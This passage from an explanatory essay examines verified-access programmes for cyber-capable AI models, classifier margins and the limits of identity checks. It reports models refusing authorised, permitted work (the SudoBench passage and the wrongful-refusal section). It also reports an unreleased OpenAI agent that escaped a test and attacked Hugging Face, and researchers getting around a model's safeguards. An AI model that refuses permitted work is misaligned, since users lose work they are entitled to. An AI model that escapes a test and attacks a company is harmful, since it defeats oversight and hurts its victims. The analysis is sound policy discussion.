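Anthropic defends its margin by citing the model's abilities. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 131 (52%) for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the rates would be lower against a normal installation. Still, the difference suggests that if a classifier missed an attack, Mythos 5.1 would help the attacker much more than Opus 5 would. Anthropic also says it accepted more false positives so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

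The margin also serves as a buffer, because someone who finds a minor way past the classifiers may reach only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says this happened when Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. Its evidence is that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities.

That argument also supports the critics, since blocking help that weaker models already give prevents little harm. The block makes sense mainly as a way to protect the model's more dangerous abilities. Whether that protection justifies the block's drawbacks depends on how often bypasses reach only the margin and not those abilities. Anthropic's accounts include examples of this but no rate.

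### Who can get verified, and what they still can't do

The programmes favour organisations, especially for offensive work. A penetration tester who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. Anthropic admits smaller firms, but they need at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Applicants for Red Team Access also need background checks and devices controlled by the organisation, which are easier for a large company to provide. According to a reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, verified access through Cursor was open to enterprise teams but not to individual plans.

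The objection is weaker for defensive work than it was in the spring, because individuals can now apply for Defense Access. The programme still requires planning, since even a two-day review would be slow for a team that discovers an intruder on a Saturday, and an administrator may then have to assign the access. Hugging Face doesn't report whether it had applied for verified access before the attack.

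Approved users can still face wrongful refusals. Anthropic warns verified users that the model may refuse permitted work and that classifiers may block it. OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even under Daybreak Red, and asks users to contact support if these block clearly defensive work. Neither company's description of its programme gives a rate of wrongful refusals, so outsiders can't tell how much verification reduces them.

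Telling the model that a user is authorised may not stop it from refusing their requests. In *SudoBench*, several models refused many authorised requests even when given this information. A developer therefore has to train the model to act on verified permissions as well as relax the classifiers.

### Attackers and defenders with open-weight models

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't need anyone's approval. Bianco argues that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. He also argues that commercial models' better reasoning used to justify accepting their restrictions, but open-weight models have closed most of that gap. He recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep an alternative ready. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails* (2026) reports a related fear that the restrictions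 will drive customers from American companies to their Chinese rivals.

Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, examined the session logs of an attacker who relied mainly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and used Claude Code only to test connections and settings. But OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an intruder who used Claude Code to drive most of the attacks. So some attackers can do without commercial models, but safeguards can at least hinder those who still choose them.

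The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders turn to open-weight models, but not that attackers do, because the agent that attacked the company was an unreleased OpenAI model. It had escaped from a test for which its safeguards had been removed.

The objection is strongest for work that open-weight models already do well, such as analysing the attack on Hugging Face. It is weaker for exploit development if Mythos 5.1 can write exploits that open-weight models can't.

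Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company, so some defenders would prefer a local model even if commercial ones never refused them.

### What an identity can't settle

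Verification establishes who someone is, where they work and perhaps what they are qualified to do, but not what they want. The departing engineer who plans to sell the results of a scan would pass every check. OpenAI acknowledges in the Japanese version of its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse, only to reduce the risk in combination with other safeguards.

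Verified users are easier to hold responsible. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares verification with know-your-customer rules for banks. US law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money, even if the banks had deliberately avoided finding out. Under the terms of OpenAI's programme, by contrast, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over misuse of the approved credentials. This gives the customer a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it won't deter someone who has stolen a login.

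A thief who takes over a verified account gets its relaxed safeguards, so both companies impose security requirements on these accounts. OpenAI requires individuals to use a physical key, which is harder to copy than a password. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their programs' keys at least every seven days, and starting December 15 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules make theft harder and limit how long a stolen key works, but if a theft succeeded, Claude would still receive the thief's requests from a verified account.

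An authorised person can also do more than they have permission to do. OpenAI's policy forbids dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization" as well as work with no authorisation. But a penetration tester may have permission to attack one server and not the one next to it, and the agent may never see the contract that sets this limit. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to confirm that someone authorises each test, but this promise about future tests doesn't verify each one. A company can enforce the limit better by giving the agent access only to the approved machines.

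Even perfect verification would leave one difficult case for the codebase scan. Suppose the intruder is a security engineer with verified access at another company. Anthropic's standard approval covers work on the organisation's own code, but a stolen codebase looks like any other folder once he has copied it to his work computer. Claude would receive a request from a real professional, in a verified account, for the kind of work that Anthropic approved.
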